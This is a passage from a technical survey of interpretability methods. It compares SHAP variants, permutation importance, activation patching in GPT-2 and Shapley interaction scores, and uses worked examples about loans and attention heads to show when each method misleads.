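where t is the score needed for acceptance. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of people who follow the advice will be accepted. König and colleagues prove that an accurate model meets this requirement, on average over similar people, if the action changes only causes of the outcome and no hidden variable confounds the relationships.

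*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) explains that advice may stop working if it changes only the prediction and not the outcome. Once many people follow it, the feature becomes a weaker sign of the outcome, and a retrained model will rely on it less. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter standard. If the original model would accept someone who has followed the advice, the updated model must accept them too, however much of the new data it uses.

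Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model this process as a loop. The lender publishes a linear model, applicants respond to it, and the lender retrains it on the changed data until the model stops changing. In simulations based on two credit datasets, the more strongly applicants responded, the worse an ordinary model did compared with one trained to allow for their response. But Avasarala and colleagues assume the lender knows the causal model, including how each action affects repayment.

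Explanations of the prediction are still useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision. König and colleagues imagine a person refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would hide the reason for the refusal. To contest it, the person needs to know that entering a different country on the form would have lowered the predicted risk, which is an effect of the input on the prediction.

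### Evidence for an outcome effect

To claim an effect on the real outcome, an analyst can defend a causal graph that includes the outcome. The analyst must justify the direction of each arrow and the absence of hidden common causes, then check that the effect is identifiable. Given the graph for breakfast and diabetes, the effect is identifiable, and the analyst should compare diabetes rates between people who ate different breakfasts, without adjusting for glucose. This comparison will correctly find no effect.

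According to the graph, the records are not enough to estimate the discount's effect, because customers' need for the product affects both discounts and renewals and nobody has measured it. The company could try to measure that need, or it could run an experiment that assigns discounts at random. Customers with large and small discounts would then need the product equally on average, so the difference in their renewals would estimate the effect of the discount.

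When a full experiment is impossible, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for partial randomness. A company that can't randomly assign customers to use a new product feature can email a random selection of them to encourage its use. It can also compare groups that received a change at different times, or customers just above and below a cut-off for special treatment.

If a company assigns discounts at random, customers' hidden need for the product no longer distorts the association between discounts and renewal. The company can then estimate the effect of discounts on renewal by training a predictive model on this data and comparing its average predictions at two discount levels.

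## Whether tests on unrealistic inputs and activations mislead

Marginal SHAP and activation patching can both put a network in a state that no real input produces. For example, Frye and colleagues point out that marginal SHAP can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband" in census data.

### Scores that depend on rare customers

Suppose a loan form asks whether applicants own a home and whether they pay property tax. Almost half of applicants answer yes to both questions, and almost half answer no to both. One in 1,000 owns a home without paying the tax, and one in 1,000 pays the tax without owning a home.

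Two networks both give 10 points for two yeses, 0 points for two noes and 0 points to people who only pay the tax. They differ only for homeowners who pay no tax, who get 10 points from network A and 50 from network B. An applicant who answers yes to both questions gets these scores:

| Network | Marginal score of home | Marginal score of tax | Conditional score of home | Conditional score of tax |
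| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 15 | −10 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

To find the value of knowing only that the applicant owns a home, marginal SHAP sets everyone's home answer to yes and keeps their tax answers. Half of the resulting rows describe homeowners who pay no tax, although such people make up 0.1% of real customers. The average output over these rows is 10 for network A and 30 for network B.

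The networks' outputs match for 99.9% of customers, yet their marginal scores are very different. Network B's scores correctly reflect that changing this applicant's tax answer to no would raise the output from 10 to 50, but we learn little from that response about how the network sorts ordinary customers. Conditional SHAP has the opposite weakness, because it barely reflects the rare cases. It also gives tax half of the credit in network A, which doesn't use the tax answer.

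Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* acknowledges this but still defends using such explanations to detect bias.

### Shuffled features

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studied this problem in permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's error grows. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

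In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and small neural networks trained on 2,000 rows ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Without the correlation, the rankings matched the true weights. Linear regression ranked the features correctly in both cases.

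A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on the first of two correlated features, so the second should have had no importance. Shuffling the second feature created many rows with a high value of one feature and a low value of the other, a combination almost absent from the training data. Each tree in a random forest predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same region as the new row. For these shuffled rows, that region may contain training rows where both features are high or rows where both are low, so the forest's output depends on the second feature too. A hundred neural networks trained in the same way instead varied much more in their outputs far from the data than close to it.

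The method correctly describes the forest, because the forest does respond to the second feature in the empty corners. But that doesn't mean the second feature helps the forest predict real cases. With a neural network, a score that depends on the empty corners may also change when someone retrains the network.

Hooker and Mentch recommend redrawing a feature from its distribution given the others, or retraining the model without it. In hourly bike rental data, temperature seemed important when they shuffled it without retraining the model, but quite unimportant when they retrained after shuffling. Retraining avoids extrapolation, but it measures how much a new model depends on the feature, not how the existing model uses it. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also blame extrapolation and propose three alternatives,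 including knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of features that preserve their correlations.

### What to put in place of a missing part

Every common replacement for a missing part of an input or an activation has a weakness.

| Replacement | Reason to use it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros or black pixels | Simple and repeatable | A part that is already zero or black always gets a score of 0 |
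| Grey patch | Hides detail without making the region black | Adds a flat area and sharp edges that few photographs contain |
| Mask token | Marks a word as missing | A model trained without mask tokens has learned no response to them |
| Average | Close to the middle of the data | The average of several real values may never occur itself |
| Value from another case | Real when taken alone | May not fit with the parts that stay |
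| Added noise | Needs no matching example | Can disrupt more than the information under study |

Sarpong and Commey name sensitivity to the reference input as a common failure of attribution methods. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of reference matters in activation patching. When they replaced the subject instead of adding noise, the peak for factual recall was weaker, and they also found differences in GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences about Mary and John.

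They corrupted the second "John" by either changing it to "Mary" or adding strong noise to the numbers that represent it. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, changing the name identified three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers. Adding noise identified two S-inhibition heads and no name movers.

The name movers' attention may explain this. In normal sentences, they give 58% of their attention to the right name. Changing the repeated name shifts their attention to the other name, which is correct because the answer has changed. With noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' original activations recovers only 49% of the logit difference after noise, compared with 104% after a name change, so the noise seems to have disrupted other parts of the mechanism too.

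Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible, though they don't claim that results from noise are illusions. The researcher must still make an important choice about which words to replace. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", they found all three name movers with almost every version of the method.

### A dormant path in GPT-2

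Researchers often patch only part of a layer's activations. Many think that networks represent concepts as directions, which are weighted combinations of activations. To patch along a direction, they calculate

patched = original + (p_source − p_original) × v

where v is a list of weights with a length of 1, and p is the sum of a run's activations multiplied by those weights.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how tests on unrealistic activations can mislead, using a tiny network that copies its input. For an input of x, the three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 on real inputs but would affect the output if someone changed it.

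Suppose the original input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Patching along the direction that gives equal weight to the first two units also changes the output to 5. The two runs differ in the first unit, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, so the three units become 3, 2 and 1. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that this direction normally carries the input to the output, although only the third unit does.

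Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by optimising the effect of patching along it. They patched in activations from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, and a successful patch would make the model rank the wrong name above the right one. They searched the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and separately searched the residual stream after that layer.

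| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference, MLP | Reduction in logit difference, residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole layer slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. Such directions are easy to find because the MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's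 weights with random numbers.

They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that made it say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. These directions also stopped working when their disconnected part was removed. A patch of this kind is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the layer's weights, which may explain why editing a fact can succeed in a layer where tracing does not locate that fact.

### The reply from Stanford

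Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search helped write *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that these directions are facts about the network's geometry, not illusions, and that the test can reject good explanations. For example, in the tiny network, removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, although everyone agrees that this unit carries the input.

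The same calculation gives 2.6 for the disputed direction, so the good direction does worse on the test than the bad one. These figures assume the remaining part of each direction keeps its reduced length. If we rescale it to a length of 1, as in the patching formula, both directions give the full 5. Either way, the test can't separate good from bad directions in this network, whose output is a single number.

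Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. A 50% reduction in the logit difference may just mean that the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect is large for a single component, since three like it would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiment on facts was learned from a single pair of facts and would probably not work for others.

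The objection to the experiment on facts is a good one, but it does not apply to the experiment on names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing. Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment and got similar results, with 70% of answers changed in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The patch of the whole layer and the random weights also support the case for a dormant path, and neither depends on the disputed test. So the MLP direction can influence GPT-2's answer, but there is little reason to think it normally carries the order of the names.

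### How far patched activations stray

The problem affects individual units as well as learned directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching individual units can produce unnatural states for almost any shape of the natural activations. For example, if the natural activations of two units fill a circle with a radius of 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Patching the second unit's value from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the units' axes avoids this.

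In Llama-based language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, three methods of altering activations produced activations that were further from natural ones than natural samples were from each other. The methods were adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search.

An experiment that moves an activation far from realistic values can still support sound claims about the output if later layers don't respond to movement in that direction. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show when unrealistic activations do mislead. The network adds up three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, with totals of 0.25 and 0.5, and class B inputs activate none.

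Adding the average difference between the classes to the two class B activations moves both into class A, with totals of 0.25 and 0.5 again. But one of these totals comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. A patch can therefore produce the expected output without using the normal mechanism, so this result doesn't show that the network uses the average difference to separate the classes.

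An unnatural activation can also have effects that a test misses. In an extended version of this network, the same patch produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, including some where C would not normally occur.

### More realistic replacements

For inputs, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise between marginal and conditional SHAP. It defines the value function as

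v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

where Z is a region that contains the realistic inputs. The method sets the known features by intervention, then averages the output only over combinations inside Z.

If we exclude both rare combinations in the property-tax example, networks A and B get the same scores, 2.5 for each feature, so network B's strange response no longer affects its scores. But network A's tax score is no longer 0, even though the network does not use that entry. The paper's simulations show the same trade-off. As the researchers made larger changes to a model's behaviour outside the realistic region, errors in the unrestricted scores grew, while the restricted scores stayed closer to those of the original model. The researchers acknowledge that this robustness reduces causal accuracy.

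Researchers can keep patched activations closer to the original run by using pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible, though the result is still a mixture of two runs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising rank a model's attention heads. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings correlated at 0.996. On the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped names within the sentence and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. In larger models, it fell as low as 0.10 on tasks with less similar prompts.

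When Grant and colleagues search for a direction, they penalise each patched activation's distance from the average of natural activations that have the intended combination of properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. In a synthetic task, the measured divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and patches still had the intended effect more than 99% of the time. In another synthetic test, directions with less divergence worked better on classes outside their training data.

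The penalty reduces but can't eliminate the risk of activating a hidden path. An average of natural activations may also be unnatural. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit example, the average of the two class A activations has a total of 0, so the network would not assign it to class A.

### What would settle the question for one network

A test on an unrealistic input or activation shows what the network computes in that case. This matters if the network may encounter such a case in use, for example because an applicant can enter any combination of answers on a form. The result may not explain the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs, which might never trigger the same response. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence about unusual cases as evidence about ordinary ones, or the reverse.

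The decisive check for a claim about ordinary inputs is to repeat the intervention with replacements that occur naturally alongside the unchanged parts. If the effect stays roughly the same size and passes through units that are active in normal runs, it is good evidence about the usual mechanism. If the effect disappears, the original test found only a response to unusual states. For example, the bank could run the network on the real records of its few homeowners who pay no property tax and see how many of its decisions depend on the 50-point response.

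The remaining doubt about GPT-2's layer 8 MLP is whether it carries two signals about name order that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely but can't rule it out. Finding real sentences where the signals don't cancel and the model's answer shifts as predicted would show that the layer takes part in the task. If the signals cancelled in every real sentence, they would have no net effect on the answer, even if patching along one direction could change it strongly.

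Some features, such as monthly and annual income on the same form, can't realistically be changed one at a time. Changing only one will show whether the network uses it, but the test requires an input that no real customer would have.

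## Whether one score can describe parts that interact

Suppose one bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both a steady income and savings, and another approves anyone who has either. Both banks approve an applicant with both and reject an applicant with neither. If the approved applicant loses their savings, only the first bank changes its decision, yet savings get the same Shapley score at both banks.

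To see why, let approval be 1 and rejection 0, and let the baseline be an applicant with neither income nor savings. The first bank computes AND, so the output is 1 only when both features are present. The second computes OR, so either feature is enough. The scores are

AND: φ(savings) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1/2

OR: φ(savings) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/2

A third model, which adds half a point for each feature, gives the same score again.

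| How the two parts combine | Effect of removing one part when both are on | Effect of adding one part when both are off | Shapley score of each part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Half a point each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two parts could also be attention heads inside a network. The second column then shows the result of noising, which corrupts one head in a clean run, and the third shows the result of denoising, which restores one head in a corrupted run. Each test measures a head's effect in one context. The Shapley score averages the effects across contexts, and under AND and OR that average equals neither test's result.

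A different drawback of the single tests is that their results don't sum to the effect of switching off both parts. Switching off both changes the output by 1, but the two removal effects sum to 2 under AND and 0 under OR. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) prove in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that such leave-one-out values can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

### Three names for the difference

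Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the gap between noising and denoising with terms from medical statistics. For a single head, they compare four runs. Let Y(1, 1) be the output when the head and the rest of the model both work from the clean prompt, and Y(0, 0) the output when both work from the corrupted one. In Y(1, 0), the rest is clean and the head's activation is corrupted, and in Y(0, 1) it is the other way round. Then

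NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

INT = NIE − PIE

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the result of noising the head, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is the result of denoising it. The interaction effect (INT) measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of everything else. It is +1 for a part of the AND model, −1 for a part of the OR model and 0 when the parts' effects add. The names vary between authors, and Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called the PIE here.

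The connection to Shapley values is not a result from their paper, but it follows in one step from the two-player formula. Treat the head as one player and the rest of the model as the other. The head's contribution is the PIE if it joins first and the NIE if it joins second, so

φ(head) = (NIE + PIE) / 2 = PIE + ½ × INT

The Shapley value therefore splits the interaction equally between the head and the rest of the model. This holds only when the head and the rest of the model are treated as two players. If every head is a separate player, the Shapley value averages over many more combinations and can be different.

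### Two heads with the same average

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. The table gives the effects on the logit difference between the right and wrong names, with the two-player Shapley value added in the last column. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

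| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE | (NIE + PIE) / 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1.43 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 0.60 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 0.60 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 0.55 |

L9H9 is the most important head in the model when measured by denoising, but it ranks twelfth when measured by noising, because the model keeps most of its preference for the right name without it.

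Heads L10H0 and L8H6 both average 0.60, but corrupting L8H6 in a working model does three times as much damage as corrupting L10H0. In a corrupted run, restoring L10H0 recovers part of the answer, but restoring L8H6 doesn't help, because it directs the name movers' attention and the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary" for them to copy.

Each test used alone also ranks a group of heads too low. Four of the backup name movers, which can copy the name when the main ones fail, rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Nine of the heads that help detect the repeated name rank between 2nd and 26th by NIE, but only one of these nine, L5H5, is in the top 26 by PIE.

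### Why similar prompts shrink the interaction

The two rankings almost agree when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly identical, but they can differ greatly when the prompts are less similar. In GPT-2 medium, their rank correlation is only 0.15 on the task with Mary and John and three unrelated names.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with the formula

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and H is the average curvature of the later computation. The interaction is roughly a product of the two changes, so it shrinks faster than the effects themselves when the prompts move closer together.

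Suppose a number starts at 1, the head and the rest of the model each add δ to it, and the output is its square. With δ = 1, restoring only the head in the corrupted run raises the output from 1 to 4, a PIE of 3. Corrupting only the head in the clean run lowers the output from 9 to 4, an NIE of 5. The interaction is the difference between the two, which is 2, or 40% of the NIE. With δ = 0.1, the PIE is 0.21 and the NIE is 0.23, so the interaction is 9% of the NIE. If the later computation were linear, the interaction would be 0 for any δ.

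This explains why Vig and colleagues, who swapped a single pronoun in some of their tests, found little difference between the two measures. It also casts doubt on a common type of benchmark, in which researchers compile a known program into a transformer and check whether a method recovers the program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs, so success on them is weak evidence that a method works on networks whose components interact.

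Choosing very similar prompts to avoid the problem can make the test miss relevant heads. When the researchers only swapped the names within the sentence, the two rankings nearly agreed, but noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranked second with the unrelated names. The sentence still repeated a name after the swap, so the test barely disturbed the heads that detect repetition.

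### Removing groups of heads

Interactions between groups can make removing more components do less damage than removing fewer. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 heads of the known circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, compared with only 3.68 when they corrupted all 144 heads.

The other 118 heads account for this. When the circuit is intact, corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting them raises it by 1.08, because they now push the model towards the wrong name. If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two players, their Shapley values are about 3.50 and 0.18. The 0.18 is the correct average of a benefit of 1.44 and a harm of 1.08, but a reader would probably take it to mean that these heads have little effect.

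Smaller groups show both of the patterns from the loan example. Corrupting the induction head L5H5 lowers the logit difference by 1.08, and corrupting the S-inhibition head L8H6 lowers it by 1.21. Corrupting both lowers it by 1.79, well short of the sum of 2.30. This resembles AND, because L8H6 depends on information that L5H5 helps supply, so each head contributes less once the other is corrupted.

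Two of GPT-2's early MLP layers behave more like OR when the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing one layer lowers the score for correct years by 0.37 and removing the other lowers it by 0.52, but removing both lowers it by 1.11. Shapley values have an advantage here because they divide the full 1.11 between the layers (0.48 and 0.62, which sum to 1.11 before rounding), while the single removals leave a fifth of it unassigned.

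### Self-repair and backup heads

Self-repair is when researchers disable one component of a network and other components make up for it. The repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the other components restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component still showed up in a noising test, but at only about 30% of its actual effect.

The backup itself is harder to find. In the OR model, removing the second part while the first is on has no effect, just like removing a part that isn't connected to anything. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score that evaluates one component at a time in the intact model. Its method therefore measures each candidate's effect before and after removing a chosen set of primary components,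 and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows.

They prove that the underlying change in effect equals the sum of all the interactions between the candidate and the removed set. With three removed heads, there are seven interactions: three with a single head, three with a pair and one with all three. The method gets the sum from two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs, without measuring any interaction separately.

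Removing the three name movers in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The new ranking placed a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, rather than to damage in general. However, the analyst has to know which primary set to remove.

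Vaidyanathan and colleagues found less uniform behavior among the backup heads. After they disabled the name movers, the effect of one backup head, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another, L11H2, switched from hurting the answer to helping it. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect as before. The two studies disable heads differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Gong and colleagues define removal as setting a head's output to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues copy in its activation from another prompt.

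### Switches or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups lie dormant. They studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the signal of these core neurons gradually instead of only switching them off. A dose λ of +1 leaves the signal as it is, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has for the opposite statement.

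They found that the contribution of most later components followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which works against the core signal. If own is 1 and γ is −3, for example, the component contributes −2 in the normal model, 1 when the core signal is removed and 4 when it is reversed. A researcher who tests only the normal and reversed cases might conclude that a backup has switched on, although the component follows the same rule in all three. The average of those two contributions is 1, which equals own and does not reflect γ.

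Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, which is evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. But the researchers selected components whose output vocabulary concerned truth or falsity, and they tested one task at one position in the text. In GPT-2 small's circuit for Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

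If the linear relationship holds, a head's measured importance also depends on how researchers disable it. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing the core activation with zero or an average produces a dose that researchers don't set and that varies by prompt. Two studies of the same network can therefore report different amounts of self-repair.

### Shapley values for neurons, heads and experts

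Several researchers have applied the Shapley formula inside networks because it averages over many combinations of parts, to avoid depending on a single context. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) used it for individual neurons. *HINT* (2022) points out that a channel with no use on its own can get a high score if it greatly improves accuracy alongside others, as each input of an AND function does.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Experts are alternative blocks within a layer, and the model routes each token to some of them. One expert in an early layer had very high scores for arithmetic, language identification and factual questions. Removing it cut accuracy by 16%, while removing all the other experts in that layer made little difference.

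They then removed experts according to their scores on arithmetic and tested the model on school maths problems. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero.

Removing parts provides information that Shapley scores alone can't. Each of ten parts gets a score of 1/10 whether any one of them can do the job alone or the job needs all ten. Removing one part has no effect in the first case and destroys the output in the second, so a low score is not evidence that a part is safe to delete. Even in the first case, deleting all ten because of their low scores would destroy the output.

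The number of combinations limits exact calculation to small games. Ten heads have 1,024 combinations, 26 have about 67 million and GPT-2 small's 144 have about 2 × 10⁴³. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, keep the game small by dividing up one head at a time. A head compares a query from its own position with keys from other positions to decide where to attend, and copies values from there. With these three channels as players, eight combinations of clean and corrupted activations are enough. The query's score is

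φ(Q) = ⅓ [S(Q) − S(∅)] + ⅙ [S(QK) − S(K)] + ⅙ [S(QV) − S(V)] + ⅓ [S(QKV) − S(KV)]

where S measures how closely the head's output aligns with the direction that separates the two answers. Name movers got most of their score from queries and S-inhibition heads from keys. These scores divide up that alignment, not the effect on the model's final output.

For larger games, researchers have to approximate. *HINT* samples combinations at random. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores all 704 attention heads of TinyLlama with a pairwise approximation and finds the most important heads in the middle layers. A pairwise approximation can be inaccurate when three or more heads interact.

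### Scores for pairs

A Shapley interaction index adds a score for each pair of players. It starts from the amount by which the joint effect of players i and j differs from the sum of their separate effects, given a set S of other players:

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

and then takes a weighted average over all possible S. With only two players, S is always empty, and the index is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. It separates the two banks that the ordinary scores couldn't.

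When the two players are a head and the rest of the model, this index equals INT. From INT and the Shapley value φ, we can calculate the results of both single tests, since NIE = φ + ½ × INT and PIE = φ − ½ × INT. Reporting φ and INT for each head therefore keeps all the information about how the head interacts with the rest of the model as a whole.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) reports a similar quantity alongside Shapley scores for robot-control models. It measures whether information from earlier and later phases of a task contributes more together than separately. The measure averages over sampled contexts but doesn't use the exact weights of the Shapley interaction index.

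Scores for pairs of inputs can also hide or misrepresent interactions. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, consider a model with three binary inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two inputs leaves the average output at 1/2, and only knowing all three determines the output. Some indices give every pair a score of 0, which hides the interaction. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair a score of 1/4 or −1/4, which makes a three-way interaction look like three pairwise ones.

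They propose describing each part with three numbers based on how much it contributes in different contexts. Its unique contribution is the smallest of these amounts. Its redundant contribution is the amount it contributes alone minus the smallest amount, and its synergistic contribution is the largest amount minus the amount it contributes alone. Each part of AND gets (0, 0, 1), each part of OR gets (0, 1, 0), and each part of the additive model gets (1/2, 0, 0).

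The method finds the extremes reliably only if every combination is tested, and the researchers tested all 1,024 for ten heads in GPT-2. On a related measure for pairs, induction and S-inhibition heads had the strongest synergy, which fits the AND-like result for L5H5 and L8H6. The researchers write in their summary that heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but their own figures don't support this, since pairs of name movers had an average synergy of 0.27 and an average redundancy of 0.17. Each figure also comes from the most extreme context, so one unusual combination of disabled heads can determine the result.

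The meaning of an interaction's sign depends on whether researchers add parts or remove them. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), researchers removed features from a biological model in groups. Removing pairs had on average 74% of the effect expected from adding up the features' individual effects, and removing three had 59%. The paper concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But when an output needs two features, removing either one eliminates it, so removing both has only half the effect of the two separate removals added together. If the features were true backups for each other, removing both would have more than the summed effect. The result fits features that depend on one another at least as well as it fits redundancy.

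### Removing the interaction or reporting it

PIE scores a head on its own, without any interaction, so ranking heads by PIE fails for those that detect repetition, whose effects consist almost entirely of interaction. Using very similar prompts also hides some of these heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that only a full search over combinations could guarantee control over interactions, and that such a search is impossible for large models. They recommend treating the interaction as a finding in its own right, as epidemiologists do.

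The evidence from GPT-2 supports reporting the interaction. L10H0 and L8H6 do different jobs, which is visible in the sign of INT but not in the average of NIE and PIE. Reporting the interaction also takes little compute. All heads share the same clean and corrupted runs, so measuring NIE and PIE for 144 heads takes 290 runs per pair of prompts. If INT is close to zero, one number describes the head's effect well for those prompts. Otherwise, the researcher needs to report either NIE and PIE or the Shapley value and INT.

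Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both tests to sort the connections in a circuit. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. In GPT-2 small, OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. Adding denoising made the circuits more complete and less dependent on random choices in the search. However, the labels depend on how many connections each test keeps, and the researchers simply keep the same number for both.

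Which number to use depends on the change being considered. An engineer who plans to disable a head in a working model needs the NIE, measured with the replacement they intend to use. A loan applicant who has income and savings but might lose the savings needs the effect of removing savings while income stays. That effect is 1 at the first bank and 0 at the second, so the SHAP score of 1/2 is wrong for both.

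INT still doesn't identify which other parts a head interacts with. Induction heads and negative name movers, which lower the right name's score, both have positive INT. Yet Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling an S-inhibition head reduced both the induction heads' useful contribution to the answer and the harm from the negative name movers. Finding this required disabling the heads in pairs, which is feasible for a few suspected partners but not for every combination in a large model.

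## Whether activation patching recovers an explanation

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher wants to know what one of its hidden units does. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. The researcher replaces the unit's activation with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6), and the output changes to 12.

The patch shows that replacing the activation changed the output, but it is less clear what the unit holds. If it held only the first number, the patched output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which the actual output of 12 rules out. The unit could hold the sum of the first two numbers, which would give 9 + 3 = 12, or the sum of the last two, which would give 1 + 11 = 12.

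A patch from (4, 5, 9) would distinguish the two remaining descriptions, because the first still predicts 12 and the second now predicts 15. Showing what a part does therefore requires more evidence than showing that it matters, because it requires patches for which the rival descriptions predict different outputs.

### Matching interventions

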